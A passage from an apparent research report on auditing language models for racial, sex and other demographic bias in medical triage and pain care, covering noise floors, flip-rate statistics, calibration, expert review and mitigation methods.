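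Across six models, the noise floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The two extremes came from models of almost the same size, so an auditor can't guess a model's floor from its size or reuse a figure from another audit. Taking a majority vote over five runs removed 39% of the main model's floor, but a hospital that asks the model only once wouldn't get that benefit.

### What a real disparity adds to the flip rate

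Suppose a model recommends a drug with probability p to patients in group A and q to otherwise identical patients in group B. The answers for a pair differ if only the first patient gets the drug or only the second does:

expected flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq.

The same calculation for two runs with the same patient gives each group's floor, 2p(1 − p) for group A and 2q(1 − q) for group B. The average of the two floors is p + q − p² − q². Subtracting this from the expected flip rate leaves p² + q² − 2pq, which is (p − q)². So

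expected flip rate = average floor + (p − q)².

If p is 0.30 and q is 0.40, the floors are 0.42 and 0.48, which average 0.45. The expected flip rate is 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70, or 0.46. A disparity of ten percentage points raises the flip rate only one point above the average floor.

| Group A gets the drug | Group B gets the drug | Average floor | Expected flip rate | Added by the disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
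| 30% | 30% | 42% | 42% | 0 points |
| 30% | 35% | 43.75% | 44% | 0.25 points |
| 30% | 40% | 45% | 46% | 1 point |
| 30% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 4 points |

A high flip rate can therefore be pure noise, as in the first row, where the model treats both groups identically and still changes its answer in 42% of pairs. In a small pilot, Bellibatlu and colleagues found that 6 of 24 decisions changed when they described the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the American public insurance for people with low incomes. That might have looked like bias, but 5 of 24 changed when the description stayed the same. (Even that comparison is shaky, because one step of the reference prompt had different wording.)

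A flip rate close to the floor doesn't show that a model is fair, either. In the emergency department cohort that Young and Matthews describe, the gap between men and women in opioid treatment is about ten points. A gap of that size adds only one point to the flip rate, which an audit of a few hundred cases could easily miss. The flip rate can even fall below the floor despite the disparity. If the auditor measures the floor only for group B, the floor is 48% and the flip rate is 46%.

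Stable overall results don't rule out this kind of noise. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that the *Nature Medicine* audit ran 100 of its cases five times and found no significant difference between the repetitions. But a model that recommends a drug to a random 30% of patients in each run will have a stable overall rate, even though its recommendations for individual patients often change between runs.

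### Counting which group each flip favours

A better test uses the direction of each flip. In the example with 30% and 40%, only the patient from group B gets the drug in 0.70 × 0.40, or 28%, of pairs, and only the patient from group A gets it in 0.30 × 0.60, or 18%. The ten-point difference equals the whole disparity. Noise alone causes flips equally often in each direction, so it cancels out on average when the auditor subtracts one count from the other.

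The usual method for this is McNemar's test, which ignores the pairs with matching answers and checks whether a fair coin could explain how the remaining flips split between the groups. In 1,000 pairs in total, about 280 flips would favour group B and 180 group A. A fair coin would produce a split that uneven less than once in 100,000 attempts. But the total of 460 flips is only 10 above the floor of 450, well within the range of chance. So the split of 91 to 10 in DeepSeek's chest pain ratings is much stronger evidence of bias than Nemotron's high flip rate.

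Small audits still miss real disparities, even with a signed test. A test's *power* is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. When Bellibatlu and colleagues simulated an audit of a model that favoured one group by about ten points in every case, the test detected the difference 15% of the time with 50 cases, 44% with 100 and 94% with 300. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance threshold, an audit with one pair of answers per case needs roughly

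7.8 × (flip rate − d²) / d²

cases, where d is the disparity. That is about 350 cases for a model that recommends the drug to 30% of one group and 40% of the other. If the figures are 30% and 35%, it is nearly 1,400.

The test also misses disparities that cancel out. A model might undertreat women with chest pain and overtreat women with stomach pain by the same amount. In a simulation of this pattern with 300 cases, the test gave a significant result only 5% of the time, which is the rate its threshold allows by chance. To find such a pattern, auditors need to run both versions of each case many times, or at least analyse different kinds of cases separately.

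### An audit of pain treatment

Young and Matthews (November 2026) used many of these precautions to test whether models repeat the human disparities in pain care. They began with four small open-weight models and six short cases, including a broken thigh bone, a migraine and a sickle cell crisis. Each patient was a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman. Some versions stated the patient's race and sex, while others gave only a name.

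In a pilot, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, such as 9 out of 10. When asked to assess the pain themselves, the models repeated that number in 61% to 100% of their answers, depending on the model. An audit with such cases would find equal pain ratings for everyone, even if the model would be biased when judging pain for itself. Young and Matthews therefore replaced the number with a description of behaviour, such as "moaning when moved".

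The audit then expanded to 17 models, some with several settings, for a total of 24 configurations. These included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several much newer open-weight models. The audit also added 50 cases from Q-Pain, a public 2021 dataset of cases written by a clinician, which covers cancer pain, chronic pain, pain after surgery and other kinds. For each of these cases, 14 of the models rated the pain from 0 to 10, decided whether to offer an opioid, and chose a low or high dose.

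The 58,080 responses gave 1,386 comparisons between a White man and another patient. With so many comparisons, some will look significant by chance, so the researchers applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings. This reduced the number of significant differences from 25 to zero.

Six differences remained statistically significant after a less strict correction within a single configuration, and all six favoured Black patients. The largest difference in pain ratings was 0.17 points. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with its reasoning mode on, also offered opioids to Black patients about ten percentage points more often than to White men. Such differences appeared only when the case stated the patient's race.

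A result that isn't significant may just mean that the audit was too small. To show that any difference is small, researchers use an *equivalence test*. They choose a margin, such as one point on the pain scale, and check whether the whole range of plausible differences (here, a 90% interval) lies inside it. The results for the Q-Pain cases were much tighter for pain ratings than for opioids:

| Outcome | Largest difference | Comparisons within a wide margin | Comparisons within a narrow margin |
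|---|---|---|---|
| Pain rating | 0.17 points | 238 of 238 within 1 point | 237 of 238 within 0.25 points |
| Opioid offered | 10.3 percentage points | 229 of 238 within 10 percentage points | 170 of 238 within 5 percentage points |
| High dose | 9.7 percentage points | 222 of 238 within 10 percentage points | 118 of 238 within 5 percentage points |

These models gave nearly the same pain ratings to every group, but some could still have an opioid disparity of five points or more. The audit's first six cases alone couldn't rule out opioid differences of about 20 points.

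Young and Matthews also compared flips with the instability floor and found that changing the patient's identity typically changed the answer only half a percentage point more often than rerunning the same prompt. This is weak evidence against bias because, by the formula above, a shift of seven points in every case would add just half a point to the flip rate of a yes-or-no decision. The signed differences in the table are better evidence.

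The choice of model affected the recommended opioid dose far more than the patient's identity did. When the case described the patient as a White man, Llama 3.2 3B recommended the high dose in 93% of its answers and Gemma 3 12B in 6%. A copy of Gemma 3 12B on a company's servers recommended the high dose about 24 percentage points more often than a compressed copy on the researchers' own computer. Hospitals therefore need to audit the exact version and settings they use.

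### Why one name isn't enough

When the cases gave only a name, Gemma 3 12B rated the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men. Young and Matthews used two names for each group, and the difference came almost entirely from one of the two White men's names. Greg Baker's average rating was 7.67, the lowest of all 16 names, while Todd Walsh's was 7.77, within the range of the other groups. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's.

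An audit that used only the name Greg Baker could have reported that the model favours women and minorities. The two names differed by only a tenth of a point, and the researchers didn't formally test the difference, so it may be chance. But a name also suggests a person's age, class and region, and some names will have odd associations in the training text. With one name per group, an auditor can't separate a response to the name from a response to the group. Two names per group make this easier, and ten, as in the Q-Pain part of the audit, make it easier still.

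### Other studies of pain

An earlier audit by a separate team, Young, Enichen and colleagues' *Racial, ethnic, and sex bias in large language model opioid recommendations* (2024), also found no bias. The team took 40 real hospital cases and made 12 versions of each, one for every combination of six racial groups and two sexes. GPT-4 and Gemini rated the pain in all 480 versions and recommended treatment. Neither race nor sex influenced the recommendations, although Gemini recommended strong opioids more often than GPT-4. In Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences*, the study's lead authors call the results "reassuring" and suggest that such models could help address existing bias. But Young and Matthews point out that the study didn't measure how much the models' answers varied by chance, so nobody knows how large a disparity it could have missed.

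Deb and Rodman ran Hoffman and colleagues' experiment on GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. They told the models to answer as particular medical trainees, rate the pain of a Black and a White patient, and judge statements about race and biology. Overall, pain ratings didn't differ by race. But raters who endorsed more false beliefs were less likely to give Black patients a high pain rating, and this link didn't differ significantly between the models and the human trainees. This is weak evidence about the models because the analysis pooled them with the humans, and the estimate for GPT-4 alone was too imprecise to be useful.

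*LLM-Guided Pain Management* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence against the null results. The researchers tested ten models on 1,000 cases, each presented with 33 patient backgrounds and a control, and collected 3.4 million answers. For pain not caused by cancer, the models recommended opioids for about 36% of low-income patients and 41% of unhoused patients, compared with 38% of controls. For cancer pain, the figures ranged from 77% for non-binary patients to 85% for patients who were both Black and unhoused. The models also judged unhoused patients to be at higher risk of misusing the drugs, which makes the higher rate of opioid recommendations for them hard to explain medically.

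These results don't contradict Young and Matthews's. Most of the gaps between a group and the control are five percentage points or less, so Young and Matthews's audit could easily have missed them. The largest gaps involve housing, which Young and Matthews didn't test. Omar and colleagues also found almost identical pain scores for every group, but their cases included the patient's own pain rating, so the models may have copied it.

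### Different cues and rating methods

The result of an audit may depend on how the auditor signals a patient's race to the model. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of signalling race in 14.8 million prompts to GPT-5.2 and two small open models. The cues were a label, a first name, a past conversation, and a rewrite of the question in African American English. The prompts asked for advice about health, salaries or the law. One asked whether someone with unexplained weight loss should see a doctor, and allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer.

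In eight of the nine combinations of model and topic, at least two cues led to opposite conclusions about which race the model favoured. An auditor using only one cue would have reached a conclusion that contradicted those from most other cues 32% of the time for race and 23% of the time for gender.

Part of the reason is that models often don't detect the intended race. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to identify the user's race, it answered "Black" for 99% of users explicitly labelled as Black, but for only 9% to 36% of those with typically Black names, depending on the list of names. It may sometimes have answered "unknown" out of caution. Still, when an audit that uses names finds no bias, the model may have barely registered the patient's race.

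OLMo 2, one of the small models, never identified a user as Black from African American English, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers. It was responding to the wording itself. This would still harm Black patients if the model gave worse advice to people who write in this dialect, so auditors should report results for each cue, such as dialect, separately instead of averaging them.

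*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) reports that highly explicit cues led to larger differences between groups than subtle ones. Young and Matthews had suspected that explicit labels might hide a bias by making models more careful, but their own results fit the 2026 finding better, since the few differences that remained after correction appeared only with explicit labels.

An audit's result may also depend on the form of the question. An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They asked five models to rate applicants or patients, make a yes-or-no decision, or rank four people, changing only the names. None of their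 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction.

For triage rankings, though, this audit couldn't have detected a penalty as small as the one in the aid study. Vohra and Ravikiran checked their method by adding artificial disparities of known size to the triage results. The method measured a large disparity accurately but couldn't reliably distinguish the smallest ones from zero.

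The order of the list mattered at least as much as the names. People listed first gained about a tenth of a place in the ranking, roughly twice the largest demographic effect, although the difference between the two effects could be chance. An auditor who always lists the White patient first could mistake the order effect for racial bias. The models always declared a tie when the cases differed only in the names or only in a hobby. When asked what such a comparison was for, they usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. The researchers therefore had to mix stronger and weaker cases to get any information from the rankings.

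### Has the bias gone, or was the test too easy?

The best evidence that newer models have lost the most direct form of this bias is that the results agree across models and cases. GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients differently by race and gender on Q-Pain, while the 14 newer models that Young and Matthews tested on Q-Pain showed no detectable disadvantage for minority patients. GPT-4 and Gemini showed none on real hospital cases. The pain ratings are especially convincing because they leave so little room for a difference, and because doctors probably undertreat Black patients largely by underestimating their pain. Young and Matthews suggest that alignment training removed the bias, but they didn't test this. An inexpensive test would be to run the same cases on open-weight models before and after alignment.

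The best reason for doubt is that the task was short and mostly clear-cut. The models read a few sentences about a familiar problem and filled in a form. On Q-Pain, differences between the cases explained 79% to 99% of the variation in a model's pain ratings, which left little variation for the patient's identity to explain. The reference answer in all 50 cases was to offer an opioid, and 9 of the 17 configurations tested on them offered one to White men at least 95% of the time. A doctor's bias is more likely to matter when the right decision is unclear, or when a long record contains hints that the patient is unreliable. Huang and colleagues found that such stigmatising phrases lowered the level of care recommended by all nine models they tested.

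There is good evidence that stating a patient's race no longer lowers these models' pain ratings in simple cases. The evidence on opioid decisions is much weaker, and there is little on difficult cases in realistic notes. A better audit would use cases in which the model recommends an opioid about half the time, place them in full-length records, and use several names for each group. Detecting a five-point disparity would take about 1,600 such cases with one pair of answers each. Young and Matthews paid less than $15 for all their responses from commercial services, so the main cost would be having doctors write and check the cases.

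## Testing against outcomes and expert judgement

When a model gives two different answers, researchers need an outside standard to tell which is wrong. Some compare the answers with what later happened to real patients, while others ask doctors, nurses or members of the public to judge them.

### Which patient got worse?

In an outcome-grounded test, the researchers know how each patient fared. Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center published one on emergency triage in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2026. Alexander (2026) describes the method in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*. The team used records from two American hospitals to pair patients who looked equally ill on arrival, where only one in each pair later deteriorated. They asked several models which patient should go first, then added a single detail to the summary of the patient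 who got worse and asked again.

Given only neutral clinical information, the models chose the sicker patient much more often than chance. The team then tested 18 kinds of added detail in 221,556 comparisons. Calling the patient a frequent visitor to the emergency department moved the choice away from the sicker patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and it did some harm in every model and at both hospitals. Mentioning a psychiatric history moved the choice away from the sicker patient in up to 9.5%. Race, language and insurance caused no consistent harm. The results varied a lot between models, and these percentages are the worst cases.

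The test counts every shift away from the sicker patient as a mistake, which is slightly unfair to the models. If frequent visitors really do deteriorate less often than other patients who look equally ill, a model that gives them slightly less priority will be right more often than wrong. But the researchers added the label to patients they knew had deteriorated, so using it could only lower the model's score. A test with patients' real histories would show whether models give the label too much weight.

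The team's comparison of wordings partly avoids this problem. Alexander reports that stigmatising phrases did more harm than neutral phrases for the same idea in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Random changes in the models' answers can't easily explain that. But one of the neutral phrases, "established patient with multiple chronic conditions", also indicates that the patient has several illnesses, so some of the difference may be medically justified.

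### When the outcome depends on the care

Outcomes are a better standard than a nurse's rating, but they still depend partly on how staff treated the patient. Hospital records often show deterioration through staff actions, such as a transfer to intensive care. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men have the same symptoms, and 100 in each group have a dangerous infection. Doctors recognise the infection in 90 of the men and 60 of the women, and transfer those patients to intensive care. The records then show that 9% of the men and 6% of the women deteriorated, so a model that gives men higher priority will look accurate.

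Unequal care can also have the opposite effect on the figures, because patients who get worse care may become sicker. *Deadly Stigma* (Singh, 2026) compared patients just above and just below the cutoff for obesity, whose health is practically the same. Those just above it got less diagnostic effort. The clinicians whose notes became most stigmatising at the cutoff also largely accounted for the study's result on deaths. A test based on recorded diagnoses could therefore underestimate how ill the patients above the cutoff were, while one based on deaths could overestimate it.

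Good care can also hide how urgently a patient needed it. If a nurse spots a heart attack on arrival and the patient recovers, the record may show no deterioration.

Researchers can reduce these problems by using several outcomes and checking whether they agree. Deaths depend less on doctors' decisions than admissions do, and the Boston records behind *EQUITRIAGE* include deaths outside the hospital for up to a year. But deaths are rare, so a test that relies on them needs far more patients.

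### Accuracy and calibration in each group

The simplest test is to compare the share of right answers in each group. *The Accuracy and Potential Racial and Ethnic Biases of GPT-4* did this with 45 vignettes, repeating each with the patient labelled White or Black. One changed answer out of 45 moves accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, so a test this small can only find large gaps.

Calibration asks whether a model's rating means the same thing in each group. A triage model is equally well calibrated for women and men if, at every level of urgency s,

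P(admitted | level s, woman) = P(admitted | level s, man).

A model passes this test if the women it rates as urgent need a hospital bed as often as the men it rates as urgent. It can pass and still change its answer when the patient's sex changes. In this invented example, each row stands for 100 women and 100 men.

| Complaint | Share who need admission | Rating for women | Rating for men |
|---|---|---|---|
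| Severe breathlessness | 70% | Urgent | Urgent |
| Chest pain | 40% | Not urgent | Urgent |
| Stomach pain | 40% | Urgent | Not urgent |
| Mild fever | 10% | Not urgent | Not urgent |

The model rates 200 women as urgent, and 110 of them (70 plus 40), or 55%, need admission. The percentage is the same for men. Among patients rated not urgent, 25% of each sex need admission. The model also makes as many mistakes with women as with men. Yet swapping the patient's sex changes half of its ratings, and it misses all 40 women with chest pain who need admission. Counting missed cases separately for each complaint would reveal this.

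*EQUITRIAGE* seems to show something similar for DeepSeek-V3.1, the model with the clearest tilt against women. Of the patients it placed at the second most urgent level, 58% of women and 57% of men needed admission or a transfer, or died. The gap was at most 1.3 percentage points at any level.

Calibration and counterfactual tests measure different things, as Young and Matthews conclude, but calibration is also not very sensitive here. DeepSeek's tilt against women amounted to 4.4% of pairs. As a rough estimate, suppose the model places 40% of patients at each of levels 2 and 3, then moves 4.4% of the women from level 2 to level 3, and half of those women need admission. The admission rate for women would rise by only about one point at each level, well within the three points the researchers set as acceptable. The paper also doesn't make clear whether these figures include the swapped copies.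 If they do, every outcome appears once for a woman and once for a man, which would make the rates nearly equal almost automatically.

Calibration can also reveal bias that swapping misses, such as bias from understated pain scores in Black patients' notes. At each level of urgency the model assigns, a larger share of Black patients will turn out to be seriously ill, if someone eventually recognises and records the illness.

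When serious illness is more common in one group than another, a model generally can't satisfy every standard of fairness at once. Suppose it finds 80% of the seriously ill patients in each group, and half of its warnings are right in each group. If 200 of 1,000 people in the first group are seriously ill, it gives 160 correct warnings and 160 false ones, so 20% of the other 800 people get a false warning. If 100 of 1,000 people in the second group are seriously ill, it gives 80 false warnings, so only 9% of the other 900 get one. Alexandra Chouldechova proved that such conflicts are unavoidable except in special cases, such as a perfect predictor. For triage, it is probably most important that the model misses the same share of seriously ill patients in each group, because a missed emergency usually does more harm than a false warning.

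### Doctors as the standard

Someone who writes to a chatbot may never see a doctor, so there is often no outcome to check. *Sense and Sensitivity* used the judgement of ten physicians instead. For each case, three of them decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether they needed a visit, and whether they needed a test or referral. The majority answer to the original message counted as correct. GPT-4o then rewrote the messages to change or remove the patient's sex, or to make the tone more colourful or uncertain. No physician judged two versions of the same case.

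On the original messages, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the individual physicians 90.5%. Rewriting the messages in a more colourful tone lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about ten percentage points. Because rewriting might have changed the medical facts, the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. In these cases, accuracy averaged over all four kinds of rewriting still fell by 3.6 points for GPT-4o and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. It fell by only 1.3 points for MedGemma-27B, the least accurate model on the original messages.

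The physicians' accuracy hardly changed in this second analysis, but that was almost guaranteed because the researchers had picked cases on which the physicians didn't change their minds. The results are therefore better evidence that wording affects models than that it has no effect on physicians.

The majority answer of three physicians is also an unreliable standard. If the 90.5% comes from comparing each physician with a majority that included that physician, the three must have split two to one on more than a quarter of the decisions. If most doctors underestimate a certain kind of patient, the majority answer will have the same bias.

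### Judging longer answers

Many health questions have no single right answer to compare with the model's. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, developed a way for people to judge longer answers and tried it on Med-PaLM 2, an older medical model from Google. Raters looked for six faults:

- The answer is inaccurate for some groups.
- It leaves out some groups' experiences, for example by discussing incontinence only in women who have given birth.
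- It uses stereotypes.
- It explains a disparity without mentioning causes outside the patients' control.
- It accepts a prejudiced assumption in the question.
- It could deny some groups information or help.

Raters used these criteria to judge one answer, to compare two answers to the same question, or to compare answers to two questions that differed only in the patient's identity or circumstances. In the last case, they first decided whether the ideal answers should differ. A model that suggests malaria to a patient in Kenya but not to one in Ohio therefore isn't rated as biased for that difference alone, though a simple flip rate would count it as bias.

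The team also released EquityMedQA, a collection of 4,619 questions meant to provoke biased answers. Some are openly prejudiced, some are neutral questions about conditions with known disparities, and one set covers tropical diseases. Med-PaLM 2 generated most of the questions. Health equity experts found bias in 12.6% of the model's answers to them, compared with 3.0% of its answers to ordinary health questions. Because the EquityMedQA questions were designed to provoke bias, the 12.6% figure is a poor guide to how often patients would encounter it.

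### How far the raters agreed

The raters were 11 physicians, nine health equity experts and 262 members of the US public. Physicians and experts reported similar rates of bias on EquityMedQA as a whole, but on a mixture of ordinary and provocative questions, experts reported bias in 22.0% of ratings and physicians in 7.8%. The public reported more bias than either group. Among the public, younger people reported more bias than older people, and Black people reported more than White people.

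Agreement within each group was modest on one statistic and poor on another. Both statistics measure how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two raters each flag 10 of 100 answers. They agree that 83 answers are fine, but only three answers are flagged by both, so they agree on 86 overall. If chance agreement is assumed to be 50%, as it would be for two coin tosses, κ is 0.72. But two people who each flag 10% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time, and with that figure κ is only 0.22.

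Raters also missed known errors. Med-PaLM 2 repeated the false belief that skin thickness differs by race, and only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts flagged it. Most raters also saw no bias in answers that recommended a kidney calculator with a race term. The typical rating took about a minute, which may be too little time to check a medical claim.

Suppose each rater has a one in five chance of noticing such an error. Most of the answers got only one rater, who would miss it 80% of the time. A majority vote of five raters would do worse, missing it 94% of the time. Counting an answer as biased if any of the five flags it would cut the miss rate to 33%, but if each rater wrongly flags 3% of sound answers, this rule would also count 14% of sound answers as biased. A checklist of known false claims would probably help more than extra raters.

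### Questions about LGBTQIA+ patients

*Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* (Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from 2024 on 38 questions and patient notes, 21 of which mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity. Depending on the model, reviewers found 43% to 62% of the answers inappropriate when the prompt mentioned such an identity, and 47% to 65% when it didn't. A comparison of these rates would not have shown a disadvantage for prompts that mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity.

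The errors themselves differed, however. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote that testosterone would suppress a transgender man's sperm production, and suggested freezing his sperm. Claude 3 Haiku listed a man's male sexual partners as a reason to consider covid-19 when he had a runny nose and a cough. None of the models suggested preventive doxycycline, an antibiotic, for a man who had unprotected sex with both men and women. Comparing a model's answers before and after swapping the patient's identity can't reveal an omission that both answers share. Other mistakes had nothing to do with identity. GPT-4o recommended a heart tracing for a student partly because he was interested in cardiology.

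The study is small, and the three medical trainees who judged the answers had also helped write the prompts. They knew which prompts mentioned an identity and looked for bias partly by comparing the paired answers, so they may have noticed faults more readily in the LGBTQIA+ versions. Claude 3 Haiku refused to answer three prompts, all of which mentioned an identity. If it had refused three prompts at random, all three would have mentioned an identity about one time in six.

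### Nursing care plans

Checking which topics an answer covers can give a different result from judging its quality. In *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases in the Content and Quality*, Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 9,600 care plans for a heart patient who insults a nurse after the nurse fails to find a vein. They varied the patient's sex, age, income, education and home area, and ran each of the 96 combinations 100 times. Two researchers recorded which of eight themes each plan covered, and two senior cardiac nurses rated the quality of 500 plans.

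Plans for low-income patients were 10% less likely than those for high-income patients to suggest changes to the patient's surroundings. Yet the nurses scored low-income patients' plans 0.33 points higher for completeness than middle-income patients' plans, on a five-point scale. The two methods gave more consistent results for sex. Plans for women were 10% less likely to cover safety, and the nurses rated them 0.34 points lower for safety. In this scenario, though, safety may partly mean protecting staff from an angry patient, so the model may have been stereotyping men as dangerous rather than neglecting women.

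The nurses agreed far more closely than the EquityMedQA raters did, with κ between 0.76 and 0.81. They had practised together with a detailed manual, and they were judging whether a plan was safe and complete, which is more concrete than whether an answer is biased. But they worked in the same department, so they may also have shared habits.

### Testing a finished product

The products patients use add instructions, safeguards and sometimes retrieval to the underlying model. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), a team led by Ashwin Ramaswamy of Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, through its ordinary website. They wrote 39 scenarios, each with and without test results, and made 16 versions of each of these 78 by varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced a barrier to getting care, and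 whether the message included an "anchoring" remark, such as a friend playing down the symptoms. They entered each of the 1,248 prompts in a new conversation. The service had to recommend home care, an appointment within weeks, a doctor within 48 hours, or the emergency room.

The table shows how often it rated clear, urgent cases too low, and how often its rating shifted in borderline ones. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect.

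| Change | Clear cases rated too low | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Borderline cases that shifted | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black patient | 14.3% → 17.0% | 1.96 (0.51–7.53) | 9.6% → 7.1% | 0.61 (0.27–1.36) |
| Woman instead of man | 14.3% → 17.0% | 1.96 (0.51–7.53) | 7.5% → 9.2% | 1.38 (0.63–3.06) |
| Barrier to care | 17.0% → 14.3% | 0.51 (0.13–1.95) | 7.1% → 9.6% | 1.63 (0.73–3.64) |
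| Anchoring remark | 17.9% → 13.4% | 0.31 (0.07–1.30) | 3.3% → 13.3% | 11.69 (3.74–36.57) |

Only the anchoring remark had a significant effect, and only in borderline cases. But the results can't rule out a serious bias, because the interval for the effect of race in clear cases includes both a halving of the odds of a dangerous mistake and a sevenfold increase. The prompts also never described anyone as White, so the test compared Black patients with patients of unstated race.

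The test had even less power than the number of prompts suggests. Of the 35 ratings that were too low, 28 came from the 32 versions of one asthma scenario, where race and sex could make little difference because the service nearly always gave the same wrong answer. This scenario also accounts for most of the study's best-known result, that ChatGPT Health underestimated 51.6% of emergencies. That figure covers only two scenarios, asthma and a complication of diabetes. The service made no such mistakes in 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and torn aortas.

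Repeating one scenario many times can reveal a gap that a broader test misses. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) gave three models the same neurological symptoms, 30 times for each description of the patient. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 25-year-old men to the emergency room in 96.7% of runs and women of the same age in 6.7%. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 66.7% and 6.7%. The gap disappeared at age 65. Severity scores were similar throughout, so an audit of those scores alone would have missed the difference. The gaps are too large to be chance, but they come from a single scenario. They also don't show which advice was right, since some neurological conditions are more common in young women.

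The format of the ChatGPT Health test is also disputed. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) object in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* that the test forced the service to pick a letter and kept it from asking questions, as it might in a real conversation. A test with one message and one reply also can't detect whether a chatbot would ask some patients more questions than others, or accept some patients' answers more readily.

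Results for one product don't carry over to another. *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test* (Jia, Omar and colleagues, 2026) found that this tool for clinicians tended towards caution. Companies can change a product without notice, so auditors need to record the date of each test and repeat it after updates.

### Which design finds which fault

An auditor should choose a design based on the suspected fault. In the table, "harm to patients" means actual injury, not an answer that looks dangerous.

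| Design | Stereotype | Missing knowledge | Poor fit to setting | Unequal error | Harm to patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for invented patients | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Examining a model's internals | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Questions with set answers | Only if the questions target it | Yes | Yes, if they reflect local practice | Yes, with enough cases for each group | No |
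| Changing the patient's description | Yes | No | Only if the country changes too | Finds a difference, but not which answer is wrong | No |
| Accuracy and calibration by group | Only if it causes errors | Only if it causes errors | Only with local records | Yes, unless errors cancel out or records hide them | No |
| Outcome-grounded test with added details | Yes | No | Only with local records | Yes, if unequal care hasn't distorted the outcomes | No, but it identifies dangerous errors |
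| Expert review | Yes | Yes, if the raters have the knowledge | Yes, if the raters know the setting | Only with many answers and raters | No, only likely harm |
| Structured test of a finished product | Yes, for the details that vary | Yes, for the conditions it covers | Only with local scenarios | Yes, with enough varied scenarios | No |
| Trial with real patients | Not directly | Not directly | Yes, for the places in the trial | Yes, with enough patients from each group | Yes |

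## Reducing disparities and the duty to test for them

Developers and hospitals can try to reduce bias at many points, from the trials that produce medical evidence to the wording of a prompt. Broader trials take years, while anyone can change a prompt in a minute. Several quick remedies have made some models worse, so anyone who uses one has to retest the model.

### Better evidence and better training text

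Where medical evidence about a group is missing, only new research can supply it. A 2022 US law requires companies to submit plans for enrolling underrepresented groups in late-stage trials, but the requirement takes effect only after the FDA issues final guidance, and the agency missed its June 2025 deadline. Even good new trials will change language models slowly, because the pretraining data still contains decades of older papers.

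Some researchers hope to fill the gaps with synthetic patients. *Large language models and synthetic health data* suggests that synthetic records could help models perform better for small groups, but it also cites a study in which synthetic sleep data were more realistic for some ages than for others. Synthetic patients can't replace a trial. In this report's earlier example, a group with 50 people per arm had a margin of error of 11.2 percentage points. If a program used their data to generate 5,000 synthetic patients per arm, the calculated margin would shrink to 1.1 points, but nobody would know any more about how the drug works in that group.

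Developers can also rebalance the text they already have, for example through counterfactual data augmentation, which adds a copy of each record with the patient's race or sex swapped. In the invented example from the first section, 70 of 100 White patients with a broken leg get a strong painkiller, as do 50 of 100 Black patients. After race is swapped, the corpus describes 200 patients of each race, of whom 120 get the drug, so the model learns the same probability, 0.6, for both groups. But if 90 in 100 patients need the drug, the model will still recommend it too rarely for both groups, and less often for White patients than before.

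Documenting a dataset's gaps shows users where to be careful with a model, though it doesn't change the model itself. *State of gender in digital health* recommends recording known gaps and filling them by adding sources selected by geography, gender, race or language. Han and colleagues want developers to include clinical guidelines from many countries in their fine-tuning examples.

Training a model on unbiased text isn't enough if later training brings the bias back. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 10,000 conversations that never mentioned a person. The resulting model treated groups alike but wasn't very helpful. They then gave it ordinary alignment training, in which a second model, the reward model, scores each answer. The model's answers improved, but it also became better at telling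 groups apart, and its yes-or-no decisions came to depend more on race and gender. The reward model was part of the cause, because it gave the same answer a higher score when the prompt described a White or male person.

### Training on matched pairs

Alignment training can also work against bias. Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, started with about 1,500 medical questions from EquityMedQA and trained four small models in three steps:

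1. Gemini, acting as the teacher, answers a question that gives no race or sex. It also writes a version that includes them, using details that a program has picked at random.
2. The small model answers the second version twice. Software checks which answer is closer in meaning to the teacher's.
3. Training makes the closer answer more likely.

Before training, one of the models, OpenBioLLM, showed gaps of more than 15 percentage points between groups on 6 of 10 medical imaging questions, with a largest gap of 35 points. After training, the average largest gap shrank for every model, both on these questions and in pain treatment. Accuracy on 500 questions about research papers didn't fall much. The method worked almost as well when each model was its own teacher.

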